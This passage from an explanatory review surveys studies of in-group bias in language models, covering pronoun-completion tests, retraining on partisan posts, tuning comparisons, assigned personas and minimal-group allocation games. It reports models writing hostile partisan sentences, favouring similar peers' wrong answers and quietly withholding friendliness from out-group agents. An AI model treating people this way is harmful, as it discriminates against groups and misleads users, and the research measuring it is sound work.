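The gap also varied with the kind of group. In the untuned version of Qwen3-8B, the odds ratios for gender, race and nationality were typically above 1.4, while those for ethnicity were close to 1 or below it. A general tendency to praise "us" and criticise "them" would not by itself produce these differences. They could come from how Chinese writers discuss each kind of group, or from developers' efforts to make models careful about some subjects.

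Liu and colleagues also scored how toxic responses were, meaning how rude or disrespectful, on a scale from 0 to 1. For nearly all the models, responses about "them" scored higher than those about "us", typically by 0.01 to 0.04. Written Chinese has a separate word for "they" when everyone in the group is female, and in several models this word led to more toxic responses than the ordinary one. Both words mean "they", so a simple "us" and "them" division cannot explain the difference. It may reflect attitudes to women, the kinds of text in which writers use the feminine form, or both.

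In WildChat's Chinese conversations, users' sentences showed no significant bias in either direction, while the odds ratios for ChatGPT's sentences were about twice as high as the users'. In the mostly English data that Hu and colleagues used, however, users were harsher about "them" than the models were. If the Chinese result is right, the models were not simply copying users' tone. They could still have been writing what users asked for, since a neutral request for an advertisement produces an enthusiastic "we". Liu and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

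In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias inside older models: two versions of GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Their 660 prompts covered 165 identities, and in some comparisons they swapped "we" for "they" while keeping the identity the same. They scored the output with a list of 10,219 words that have happiness ratings, so the result did not depend on a trained classifier.

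In 75 matched pairs of passages from each model, those about "us" scored as happier on average than those about "them". The difference was statistically significant in all four models, but in three of them it was less than half the standard deviation of the scores, so many passages about "them" were happier than many about "us". When the models predicted only the next word, the reported balance of positive over negative words was higher for prompts about "them" in all four models, so the evidence for the bias comes from the longer passages.

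To find where a model computes the tone, Prama and colleagues estimated how much the tone would change if a given internal connection carried the signal from an altered prompt, such as one with the identity replaced by "abc". A small share of the connections accounted for most of the effect. In the smallest GPT-2 model, 76% of the 300 most important connections for positive text about the in-group were also among the 300 most important for negative text about the out-group. In Llama-3 8B, only 33% were. This suggests that a model can partly separate warmth towards "us" from coldness towards "them", a distinction psychologists also make in people.

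Replacing the signals in the top 1% of connections reduced the bias score by 3% to 36%, depending on the model, which was more than replacing those in the same number of random connections did. But it also made the models worse at judging grammar, continuing everyday descriptions and predicting ordinary text. The connections apparently contribute to much more than group bias, as one would expect if the bias is part of what a model learns about how people write. The intervention was crude, and a gentler one might reduce the bias with less damage to these other abilities. Prama and colleagues state that their results do not imply that the models have social identities.

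No one seems to have published a repeat of the pronoun test on the leading chatbots of 2026, although researchers have tested GPT-4.1 and other newer models after assigning them identities. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base versions of their current models, so outsiders can't give those versions the bare two-word prompt that produced Hu and colleagues' main result.

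## Experiments that change the training

A model's output and its training text may both describe "us" more favorably than "them" without the text being the cause. Models also differ in size, design and tuning, and any of these could explain why one is more biased than another. An experiment can rule out these explanations by changing one model's training and keeping everything else the same.

Hu and colleagues took models that had finished base training and trained them further on new text. Training two identical models from scratch, one on ordinary web text and the other on text without an us-and-them bias, would have been ideal, but the team considered it too expensive.

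### Retraining on partisan posts

The new text consisted of Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Hu and colleagues made a Republican and a Democratic version of each of 12 models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They trained each version to predict the next token in a single pass through the posts, as in base training, without instructions or raters. The models then completed "We are" and "They are" as before.

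Before retraining, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher for "they" than for "we". After retraining, these figures rose to 361% and 550%, and both gaps widened in every model. The Republican version of the smallest GPT-2 model wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." The Democratic version called "them" "just as despicable as Trump supporters".

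Readers can't tell from the odds which sentences changed, so the table below converts them to percentages. The "before" figures come from sentence counts in an earlier version of the paper by Hu and colleagues. The "after" figures are rough estimates that combine those counts with the retraining effects reported there.

| Sentences | Before retraining | After retraining (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
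| "We" positive | 47% | 47% |
| "They" positive | 32% | 16% |
| "We" negative | 11% | 21% |
| "They" negative | 19% | 63% |

The positive gap grew because the models wrote fewer kind things about "them", not because they became more enthusiastic about "us". They also became more negative about both groups. Training on the posts therefore increased out-group hostility much more than in-group preference. Hu and colleagues also found the larger effect on hostility, and they describe the models as roughly five times more hostile than before. However, the odds ratio rose from 1.83 to 6.50, which is closer to a three-and-a-half-fold increase.

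According to the distillation argument, bias should follow the training text, and here it did. The same GPT-2 model wrote attacks on Democrats after training on Republican posts and attacks on Trump supporters after training on Democratic ones. But Hu and colleagues did not retrain a model on non-political posts, so part of the increase in bias could have come from the way people write on Twitter in general.

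Retraining also differs from base training because the models had already learned English and something about American politics, and the posts were the last text they learned from. In base training, the same posts would be a tiny part of a mixture that also contained recipes and court judgments, and a model would have to learn when to write like a partisan. The experiment shows that partisan text can quickly produce a strong bias, but it does not measure how much of the milder bias in ordinary base models came from such text.

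### Removing the biased sentences

To test whether the biased sentences were responsible, Hu and colleagues retrained the smallest GPT-2 model on seven versions of the posts. One version was complete, and the other six lacked half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. They found these sentences by searching for "we" and "they" words and scoring the tone with a simple rule-based program.

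Removing half of either kind of sentence reduced the biases only slightly, so the model could apparently learn the pattern from far fewer examples. Removing all of one kind reduced the biases further. Removing both kinds entirely left the biases about as strong as in the original GPT-2 model or weaker, and the positive gap almost disappeared. The remaining text was still partisan Twitter posts, so the format and the political subject cannot explain the earlier increase by themselves.

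The filtering seems to have removed only part of the bias. If the program had scored every sentence correctly, the remaining posts would have contained criticism of "us" and praise of "them", but no praise of "us" or criticism of "them". A model that learned only from such text should favour the out-group. GPT-2 ended up close to even in its positive sentences, which suggests that some of the bias from its base training survived. The program may also have missed biased sentences, since simple rules are poor at detecting sarcasm.

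This kind of filtering removes abuse of political opponents and party boasting, but it also removes a tenants' complaint about a landlord who turned off the heating and a charity's thanks to its volunteers. In the earlier version of their paper, Hu and colleagues report that training GPT-2 on the fully filtered posts removed its general tendency to write positively. They also acknowledge a tension between reducing bias and representing people's views authentically.

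*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes a more general objection to correcting such biases. The paper argues that developers can reduce a social bias by balancing their data, but that cognitive biases pervade language, and correcting one requires deciding what should replace it. In-group preference resembles both kinds of bias. Developers could balance the praise that different nations receive, but the warmer tone of "we" appears in all four collections of web text that Hu and colleagues examined. The right balance is also unclear. People usually know more about their own group's good deeds than about other groups', so some difference in tone may reflect what they know.

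Dearnaley's proposal to add text about impartial AI characters would avoid some of these costs, because it leaves the human writing in place.

### Base models compared with tuned ones

Developers try to reduce bias through tuning more often than by rewriting the training text, so Hu and colleagues compared base models with tuned versions of similar models. To test instruction tuning, they gave the bare two-word prompt to both versions of models from the OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families. Instruction tuning multiplied the odds ratio for negative "they" sentences by about 0.76 but had no detectable effect on the positive gap (a factor of 1.02).

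The effect differed greatly between model families, which the average does not show. Hostility fell after instruction tuning at all four sizes of BLOOM, in one case from an odds ratio of 2.76 to 1.13. But it rose from 1.87 to 2.57 in the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, and from 1.83 in a Pythia model to 2.69 in Dolly 2.0-3B, its tuned counterpart. Instruction tuning therefore does not reliably reduce hostility, and its effect probably depends on the tuning examples.

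Preference tuning appeared to reduce both gaps. In the largest Llama 2 model, for example, the odds ratio for positive "we" sentences fell from 2.12 in the base version to 1.11 in the chat version, and the odds ratio for negative "they" sentences fell from 4.67 to 0.72. The chat version's "we" sentences were therefore negative slightly more often than its "they" sentences.

However, the preference-tuned models also received a different prompt, with a random web sentence before the request. A few tuned models could respond to both prompts, so the two prompts can be compared on the same model. The table gives odds ratios from the earlier version of the paper.

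| Model | Positive "we", bare prompt | Positive "we", with web sentence | Negative "they", bare prompt | Negative "they", with web sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly 2.0-12B | 1.96 | 0.99 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct | 2.01 | 1.45 | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| text-davinci-003 | 2.61 | 1.29 | 1.89 | 1.59 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.94 | 1.32 | 8.66 | 1.27 |

The new prompt eliminated the positive gap in Dolly and nearly all the hostility in Gemma, with no change to either model's training. These drops are as large as many that Hu and colleagues attribute to preference tuning. Gemma's positive gap grew, so the prompt does not always lower the gaps, but its effects make the comparison between base and preference-tuned models unreliable.

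The Tulu 2 models allow a fairer comparison because they were tested both with instruction tuning alone and with preference tuning added, using the longer prompt each time. Preference tuning lowered the odds ratio for positive "we" sentences from 1.63 to 1.04 in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 1.39 to 0.92 in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio rose from 1.27 to 1.39, and hostility also rose. Preference tuning can probably reduce in-group preference in a model's writing, but the evidence that it does so generally is much weaker than the Llama 2 figures suggest.

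### Swapping the tuning data

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows what tuning changed, but not whether the result depends more on the base model or on the tuning data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated the two by exchanging tuning data between models. The researchers tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction collections, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, producing 12 tuned models.

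They tested these models for 32 cognitive biases, including in-group bias. In most tests, the model took the role of a manager and answered two versions of a question, one neutral and one designed to trigger a bias, and the researchers compared its answers. For example, the model had to decide what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. In the second version, it first had to say whether the share would be more than 74%. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no systematic bias and positive scores meaning the bias usually found in people.

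Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In the swap, this bias reversed direction between base models but hardly changed with the tuning data. On valid arguments, the OLMo models averaged −0.20 with one collection and −0.23 with the other, while the T5 models averaged 0.10 and 0.08.

Itzhak and colleagues then compared the models on all 32 biases using a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model and 0.028 when they grouped them by tuning data. They found the same pattern in six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral. They concluded that biases come mainly from base training, although even the higher score means the groups overlap a great deal.

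The results for in-group bias alone are much less clear.

| Base model | Tuning data | Scores in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | 0.04, 0.35, 0.02 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.42, 0.11, 0.40 | 0.31 |
| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.71 | 0.49 |
| T5-11B | Flan | −0.04, −0.08, 0.67 | 0.19 |

All four averages are positive, so the models tended to favour their own group in these management decisions. But neither the base model nor the tuning data predicts the score well. Tulu-2 produced the lowest average with OLMo and the highest with T5. With T5 and Flan, changing only the random seed moved the score from −0.08 to 0.67. Three runs are too few to find the source of a bias that varies this much, so the paper's general conclusion may not hold for in-group bias.

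The conclusion is also weaker evidence about human text than it may seem, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, and the experiment's measure of the base model's effect includes all these differences. Some of the biases were also nearly absent before tuning. For belief bias on valid arguments, T5 scored −0.03 in its base version and 0.50 in the version its developers had tuned. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by a latent bias that base training creates and tuning brings out. Alternatively, base models may answer such questions too erratically for any bias to appear.

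### Biases that appear during tuning

If both collections of instructions push every model in the same direction, the swap also won't reveal that effect. To find it, researchers have to compare models before and after tuning, as Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*.

Four chatbots and 285 people first responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of the group. The chatbots showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, which 404 Media explains as a preference for harm caused by failing to intervene over harm caused directly by one's actions. In a second experiment with 474 people, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", while the people were not. Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite could therefore reverse a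 model's advice.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version had both biases strongly, while the base version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Maier, one of the researchers, attributes the biases to tuning based on what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. The Centaur result supports this explanation because it suggests that the biases depend on the content of the tuning and do not come from further training alone.

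None of this concerned in-group preference, but it suggests that a chatbot's bias need not come from the web text it was trained on, even when people have a similar bias, as they do with omission. To rule out tuning as the source of a group bias, researchers would have to check whether the base model has the same preference.

The findings of Cheung and colleagues are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues. The two teams studied different biases, and companies tune commercial chatbots with much more than the instruction collections used in the swap. Base training could determine how tuned models differ from one another, while chatbot tuning adds habits they all share.

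### From wording to choices

Hu and colleagues measured only the tone of sentences. Their retraining experiments therefore show that training text can cause a model to express group bias, but not that it changes the model's choices. Filtering or tuning could also make a model's wording fairer without changing its choices.

Tuning can affect choices as well as wording. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated more than people do in economic games and responded little to incentives. They then fine-tuned agents on small datasets, which moved the agents' behaviour towards preferences chosen in advance. The chatbots in Cheung and colleagues' study were also more altruistic than people in collective action problems, and Dolan's article suggests that tuning may be the reason. But more cooperation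 does not imply less favouritism, because a generally generous model can still be more generous to its own group, as the agents in Wang and colleagues' minimal group experiment were.

A direct test would be to retrain a capable model on partisan posts, with and without the biased sentences, and give each version both the sentence test and Tajfel's payoff tables with the group labels swapped. The small GPT-2 model whose training data Hu and colleagues filtered would be a poor choice because it could hardly follow the instructions for the tables. If the partisan version wrote more harshly about "them" but divided the points as before, the posts would have changed how it writes about groups but not how it treats them.

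## What happens when a model is given a group identity

A prompt can give a language model an in-group by telling it that it belongs to one, for example with the sentence "You are a Republican". Researchers call this assigned identity a persona. They can then compare how the model treats its own side and the other side, or compare its answers with those it gives without a persona.

Models given a persona usually favour that persona's group, and there are two main explanations. The model may have learned a general pattern of loyalty in training, which any identity can activate. Or it may predict how someone with that identity would answer and give that answer, as an impartial actor could play a party activist. Both explain why a Republican persona criticises Democrats. But if the model is only playing a role, its favouritism should depend on what it has learned about each group, and should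 disappear when the persona is removed.

### Identities that come with opinions

Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, gave personas to GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. In English, French and German, the persona was someone who cared a great deal about individualism, and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, someone who cared a great deal about collectivism. The models rated their agreement with each of eight individualist and nine collectivist statements 100 times, on a scale from 1 to 9. The table shows how much the personas changed their average agreement.

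| Model | Rise for the persona's own values | Fall for the opposite values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 3.96 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.78 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 | 1.71 | 3.15 |

Dong and colleagues concluded that negativity towards the out-group exceeded warmth towards the in-group. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because the models already agreed with both individualist and collectivist statements before they had a persona. In English, GPT-3.5 started at 7.00 for individualism and 7.37 for collectivism, so its individualism score could rise by only 2 points while its collectivism score could fall by more than 6. The individualist persona used about 75% of the available rise and 62% of the available fall. Measured as a share of the available range, GPT-3.5 moved further towards the persona's own values than away from the opposite ones in four of the six languages.

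Disagreeing with collectivist statements is also different from disliking collectivists. The individualist persona put the needs of "oneself and one's immediate family" first, so a model that followed the prompt had to reject some of those statements.

In a second study, *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o party identities. The model rated each of six Republican and six Democratic statements 100 times on a scale from −3 to 3. A Republican identity raised its agreement with the Republican statements by 2.43 points and lowered its agreement with the Democratic ones by 2.97. A Democratic identity changed the scores by only 0.41 and 1.02, probably because GPT-4o's answers without an identity already leaned strongly Democratic.

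The researchers then told GPT-4o to suppose it was a man or a woman and asked it about ten sexist statements, five about each sex. Lower scores mean it rejected the statements more firmly.

| Identity | Sexist statements about men | Sexist statements about women |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.06 | −2.58 |
| Man | −1.80 | −2.08 |
| Woman | −0.54 | −2.43 |

When GPT-4o was given a male identity, it defended men more and women less. With a female identity, it defended men less but did not defend women more. Its agreement with the statements about women was already so low that it had little room to fall, but loyalty to women would not explain why it rose slightly. This result counts against the idea that a model becomes loyal to whatever group it is assigned.

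### Judging how strongly other people feel

*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tested whether a persona affects how a model judges other people's feelings. It used 6,050 short descriptions that people had written about events in their own lives, such as feeling sad after being rejected for a job. The researchers assigned an identity to both the model and the person in each description, then asked the model to rate the strength of the person's emotion from 0 to 100. The identities covered 21 nationalities, five religions and four racial or ethnic groups, which were referred to by 18 different names.

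Hou and colleagues used the same events for every combination of identities, so the events cannot explain why ratings differed between combinations. They averaged each combination's ratings over all the events, then subtracted the average for pairs from different groups from the average for pairs from the same group. They expressed this gap in standard deviations of the model's averages. Across three kinds of identity and seven versions of the prompt, the mean gap was 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-70B.

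These figures are hard to compare across models because each is measured in that model's own standard deviations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap for race or ethnicity with the simplest prompt was 1.73 standard deviations, or about 27 points out of 100. The same gap in standard deviations would be fewer points for a model whose ratings varied less. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate emotions from 0 to 10, the gap was about 1.8 points out of 10, so the size of its bias depended partly on the rating scale.

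The differences between groups suggest that the model was using what it had learned about them. Among pairs of nationalities, Llama-3.1-8B gave its lowest average rating when a persona from Palestine judged someone from Israel. Its ratings were also low when a persona from Ukraine judged someone from Russia. Its Buddhist persona made relatively little distinction between religions, which Hou and colleagues think may reflect a culture of compassion. A model playing a role would vary its ratings in this way, whereas a general preference for its assigned group would not by itself single out these pairs. But many pairs of the 21 nationalities have no such conflict, so known hostilities are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

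When the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to follow its persona strictly, the gap between nationalities grew from 2.40 to as much as 3.78. This fits the role-playing explanation, although emphasising an identity might also activate loyalty more strongly. In Llama-3.1-70B, the same instructions reduced the gap from 0.33 to about zero, so they did not always increase favouritism.

The ratings are also only indirect evidence about empathy. A persona might underestimate a foreigner's sadness because it doesn't know how people in that country express sadness, and a doctor can judge a patient's pain accurately without caring about it. Hou and colleagues present the ratings as a proxy and do not claim that models empathise with anyone.

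### Liberal and conservative personas

In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) combined personas with the pronoun test that Hu and colleagues had used on earlier models. They tested Llama-3.1, Grok-3.0, GPT-4.1, Gemma-2.0 and DeepSeek-3.1, and collected 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" from each model. They repeated the test after telling each model to consider itself a US conservative or a US liberal.

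GPT-4.1 scored every sentence from 0 (no us-and-them bias) to 100 (strong favouritism or hostility). On a sample of 500 sentences, its scores differed from human raters' scores by an average of 12.6 points. When the models had no political identity, their average scores for "We are" sentences ranged from 53.1 for Llama-3.1 to 84.8 for GPT-4.1. The table shows scores for "They are" sentences from the four models for which Prama and colleagues give figures.

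| Model | No political identity | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| Grok-3.0 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

Both identities raised the scores in all four models, and the conservative one raised them more. The first figure for DeepSeek-3.1 is doubtful, because Prama and colleagues also write that this model showed no out-group hostility without a political identity. Liberal personas generally scored at least as high as conservative ones on "We are" sentences, and the difference was largest in Llama-3.1 (92.2 versus 76.3).

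Some of the increase probably came from the change of subject. Without a political identity, the models wrote about dreamers, seashells and beautiful creatures. The prompts that assigned one also told the models to write from a US political perspective, and sentences about "them" are likely to be harsher when the subject is politics, whoever the writer is. Asking for political sentences without assigning a side would show how much the identity itself added.

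Another weakness of the comparison between liberals and conservatives is that the liberal personas may have scored lower partly because they wrote about their opponents less often. Several of the most typical "They are" sentences from liberal personas praised "them" as advocates for social justice, so "they" were often the persona's own allies. The most typical conservative sentences accused "them" of promoting socialism or undermining religious freedom. When the prompt named the opposing party as the target, hostility rose by an average of 9.1% for liberal personas and 7.7% for conservative ones, but the conservative personas still scored higher.

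The scoring also rated some harmless sentences as extreme. A liberal persona's sentence "We are advocates for evidence-based policymaking and scientific progress" received the maximum score of 100. It is flattering, but it does not mention any other group.

Prama and colleagues ran the same test on OLMoE, a small model whose training text they describe as free of social media. Its "We are" score was 20.0 with no political identity, 20.0 as a liberal and 41.5 as a conservative. They attribute the low scores to the training text, though the model's size and design could also be responsible. The unchanged score as a liberal is another sign that an identity does not automatically increase favouritism.

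### A similar peer or a correct one

A persona can also affect which facts a model accepts. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on seven question sets, including exam questions and reasoning puzzles. They do not report the total number of trials.

1. An agent received a short persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values logical reasoning, and answered a question alone.
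2. It then saw the answers of two peers, one with a persona similar to its own and one with a dissimilar persona. The peers always disagreed, and at least one was wrong.
3. The agent gave a final answer without explaining it.

Lei and colleagues measured favouritism in trials where both peers were wrong, by subtracting the rate at which agents adopted the dissimilar peer's answer from the rate at which they adopted the similar peer's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the difference was between 0 and 4 percentage points when the two peers were almost equally similar to the agent. When one peer was nearly identical to the agent and the other completely unrelated, the difference rose to 20 points for DeepSeek-V3, 21 for GPT-4o and 36 for Qwen3-8B.

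In other trials, one peer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on MMLU-Pro when the difference in similarity was largest.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 58.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 49.8 | 86.1 |

A correct answer from a similar peer helped all three models a lot, but one from a dissimilar peer helped GPT-4o only a little and DeepSeek-V3 not at all. Whatever the cause, a company that gives its agents personas could lose correct answers this way.

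Similarity had its largest effect when the agents had to choose between two peers, and mattered much less when there was only one. GPT-4o adopted a single peer's wrong answer in 38.3% of trials when the peer was similar and 30.8% when it was not. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75.5% and 72.6%. Both models often adopted a wrong answer even from a dissimilar peer.

Trusting the similar peer may sometimes be reasonable. In the sample prompt, the software engineer chooses between a data scientist who emphasises analytical thinking and an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. On a technical question, the data scientist would usually be the better guide, whatever the agent's own job. This advantage should partly cancel out across many personas, because an artist's similar peer would be another artist. A cleaner test would keep the same two peers and change only the agent's persona.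 If the engineer followed the data scientist and a painter followed the artist on the same question, the peers' expertise could not explain the difference.

Another possible explanation is that the model was trying to answer as a particular character would. The answer of someone almost identical to that character is good evidence of what the character would say, while a completely unrelated person's answer is much weaker evidence. The model would then follow the peer more as their similarity increased, which is what happened, even if loyalty and expertise played no part.

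GPT-4o's bias tended to be stronger in subjects where it was less accurate without peers, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and bias across 57 subjects. Lei and colleagues interpret this as the model falling back on identity when reasoning fails. But an agent that doesn't know the answer has more reason to rely on someone else's, so the correlation is compatible with both loyalty and role-playing.

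### How to tell loyalty from acting

A group prompt can change a model's answers on topics that the prompt does not mention. In Dong and colleagues' second study, the Republican prompt mentioned only government services and the free market, yet it also changed GPT-4o's answers about sexism. The difference between its scores for statements about men and about women shrank from 1.52 to 0.93. This change might reflect loyalty, but it does not count against role-playing, because an actor who knew the part would also fill in opinions that the script left out.

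Favouritism that real members of the group do not show would be more revealing. Suppose a model playing a dentist gave higher marks to essays by other dentists, while real dentists marking the same essays did not. The model would be adding loyalty that an accurate portrayal did not require. Even then, it might just be playing the role badly, since a model that relies on stereotypes will exaggerate. Adding the same loyalty to many unrelated roles would be better evidence of a general pattern. These studies did not compare their personas with real group members doing the same tasks, so we cannot tell from them how accurate the portrayals were.

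Favouritism that continued after the role ended would also be evidence that the model was not just acting. In most of their experiments, Dong and colleagues started a new session for every question. This kept one answer from influencing the next, but it also meant that they never observed a model leaving a role. To test this, researchers could assign a model a party, end the role, and then ask it to judge two job applications that mention different parties. They would also need a comparison conversation that includes the same partisan text as a quotation, because earlier text can influence a model that was never assigned the identity.

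Retraining could test whether different identities draw on one general pattern. Prama and colleagues trained three older models to give neutral judgements of biased sentences, using sentences written with a liberal identity, a conservative identity and no political identity. Bias then fell in all three conditions. In a version of Llama with a conservative persona, for example, the score for "They are" sentences fell from 95.6 to 35.5. Because the training covered all three conditions, it could have corrected each one separately. If training on conservative sentences alone reduced the liberal persona's bias by as much, that would suggest the two biases share a source.

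Factual errors in the group's favour are harder to interpret, because the model could be playing a character who is wrong. They would be better evidence of loyalty if the model kept making them after being clearly told to be accurate. Lei and colleagues ran a similar test, telling GPT-4o to keep its persona but judge each answer only by its factual correctness. This instruction reduced the bias substantially, and did so more than either of two longer procedures that made the agent consider other points of view. This result is easier to explain if the model was playing a role than if it valued its group's success, though any bias that remains after such an instruction would need another explanation.

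Role-playing explains more of the evidence so far, because the bias varies with the identity and the instructions. The strongest evidence for a general pattern comes from *Truth or Tribe*, where agents favoured similar peers even though their personas were built around details such as jobs and interests, which need not involve rivalry. But a model could have learned from human text that people tend to side with those who resemble them, and could apply this to any character it plays. It would then favour its own side even under an arbitrary label with no persona, while still only playing a role.

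## Allocation games with arbitrary groups

Unlike a persona, a label such as "Group A" comes with almost no opinions, interests or enemies, so a model that favours Group A can't be copying what real members of Group A believe. Several researchers have therefore run versions of Tajfel's minimal group experiment on language-model agents. Most of the agents favoured their own group, but the size of the bias depended heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the prompt.

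### Points for fellow students

Wang and colleagues stayed closest to Tajfel's design. They told 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that they were students at a boarding school, and randomly split them into two equal groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns in a payoff table. Each column set the points for two other students, whom the agent knew only by number and group.

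The researchers used three kinds of table, which differed in how many points one student lost for each extra point the other gained. The loss was one point in the equal-penalty table, about two points in the double-penalty table and about half a point in the half-penalty table. Low-numbered columns favoured the student in the top row, who was always the own-group member when the two students came from different groups. Column 7 treated both students alike. For comparison, the agents also divided points between two students from the same group.

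| Payoff table | Average column, both students from own group | Average column, both from other group | Average column, one from each | Nearest option to that last average (own group, other group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 6.78 | 6.72 | 4.67 | 4, −5 |
| Equal-penalty | 6.84 | 6.88 | 4.17 | 15, 9 |
| Half-penalty | 6.78 | 6.47 | 2.84 | 11, −10 |

The agents stayed near the middle when both students belonged to the same group and moved well to the left when the students belonged to different groups. A preference for the top row doesn't explain this difference, because it would have shown up in the same-group trials too. A preference for low column numbers doesn't explain it either, because the agents moved to high-numbered columns when the researchers swapped the rows of the equal-penalty table.

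In the double-penalty table, column 7 would have left both students with 0 points. The column closest to the agents' average gave the own-group student 4 points and took 5 from the other. Like Tajfel's schoolboys, the agents accepted a lower total to put their own group ahead.

The bias was largest in the half-penalty table, where favouring one student also raised the joint total. Column 7 took 2 points from each student, while column 1 gave 19 to the student from the agent's own group and took 14 from the other, a joint gain of 5. But column 13 had the same total and favoured the other group, so maximising the total can't explain why the agents chose columns that favoured their own group. One agent, Student 32, chose column 7 for two students of the same group and called it fair. When the students came from different groups, it chose column 1, saying it wanted to support its own group.

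### Who gets the compliments

In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) replaced the payoff table with a longer social game. Twenty agents each belonged to one of two groups with meaningless names, Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, the program paired one agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment, cooperate with or criticise its partner, gossip about someone else, offer an alliance, or give a neutral reply.

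Each action changed the agents' trust scores by a fixed amount. A compliment, for example, raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are therefore a running tally of how agents have treated each other, not opinions the models expressed.

Lee tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each one 20 times with the group labels hidden and 20 times with them visible. The table shows how much more agents trusted their own group than the other group. It also shows clustering, which is positive when pairs with high mutual trust belong to the same group more often than expected by chance.

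| Model | Trust bias, labels hidden | Trust bias, labels visible | Clustering, labels hidden | Clustering, labels visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | −0.053 | 0.093 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.083 |
| Mistral | −0.003 | 0.038 | −0.048 | −0.012 |
| LLaMA | −0.002 | 0.033 | −0.048 | −0.021 |
| Gemma | −0.006 | 0.033 | −0.049 | −0.006 |
| OLMo | −0.005 | 0.014 | −0.052 | −0.042 |

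Visible labels produced a trust bias in all six models, but the trust networks split along group lines only in Qwen3 and Falcon.

Bias was near zero when labels were hidden because the prompt did not reveal the partner's group, so the agents had no way to discriminate. This result confirms only that nothing else in the simulation creates a gap between the groups. A more useful comparison comes from runs that showed fewer labels. Normally, an agent saw the group of every other agent in each turn. When it saw only its own label and its partner's, between 34% and 80% of the bias remained, depending on the model.

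The agents discriminated mainly by withholding friendliness. Qwen3 gave neutral replies to members of the other group 30 percentage points more often than to members of its own, but it hardly ever criticised anyone. In Falcon's runs, visible labels reduced average trust between groups from 0.672 to 0.624 but left average trust within a group unchanged at 0.670.

Someone who counted only the types of action in the logs could easily miss this. LLaMA's agents complimented their partners in about 85% of turns, and making the labels visible changed no action's share by more than 0.6 percentage points. But own-group members received compliments 11.9 points more often than outsiders did. Lee calls such discrimination invisible to standard audits of action logs, though an audit that also recorded each recipient's group would reveal it.

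Lee also tested whether scarcity increased the bias, as Sherif's explanation of group conflict might suggest. When agents could cooperate or offer alliances only twice in every ten of their turns, the average bias fell in all six models, slightly in some and substantially in others. This is a weak test of Sherif's idea, because the groups were not competing for a prize and the limit also gave agents fewer chances to favour anyone.

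The study's standardised effect sizes range from 0.84 to 4.52, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Lee warns against applying that benchmark here, because these figures express the bias relative to the variation between matched simulation runs, not between people. The trust scores also depend on rules that let small differences accumulate over 500 turns. The percentages of friendly and neutral actions are a better guide to what the models did.

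### When giving has a price

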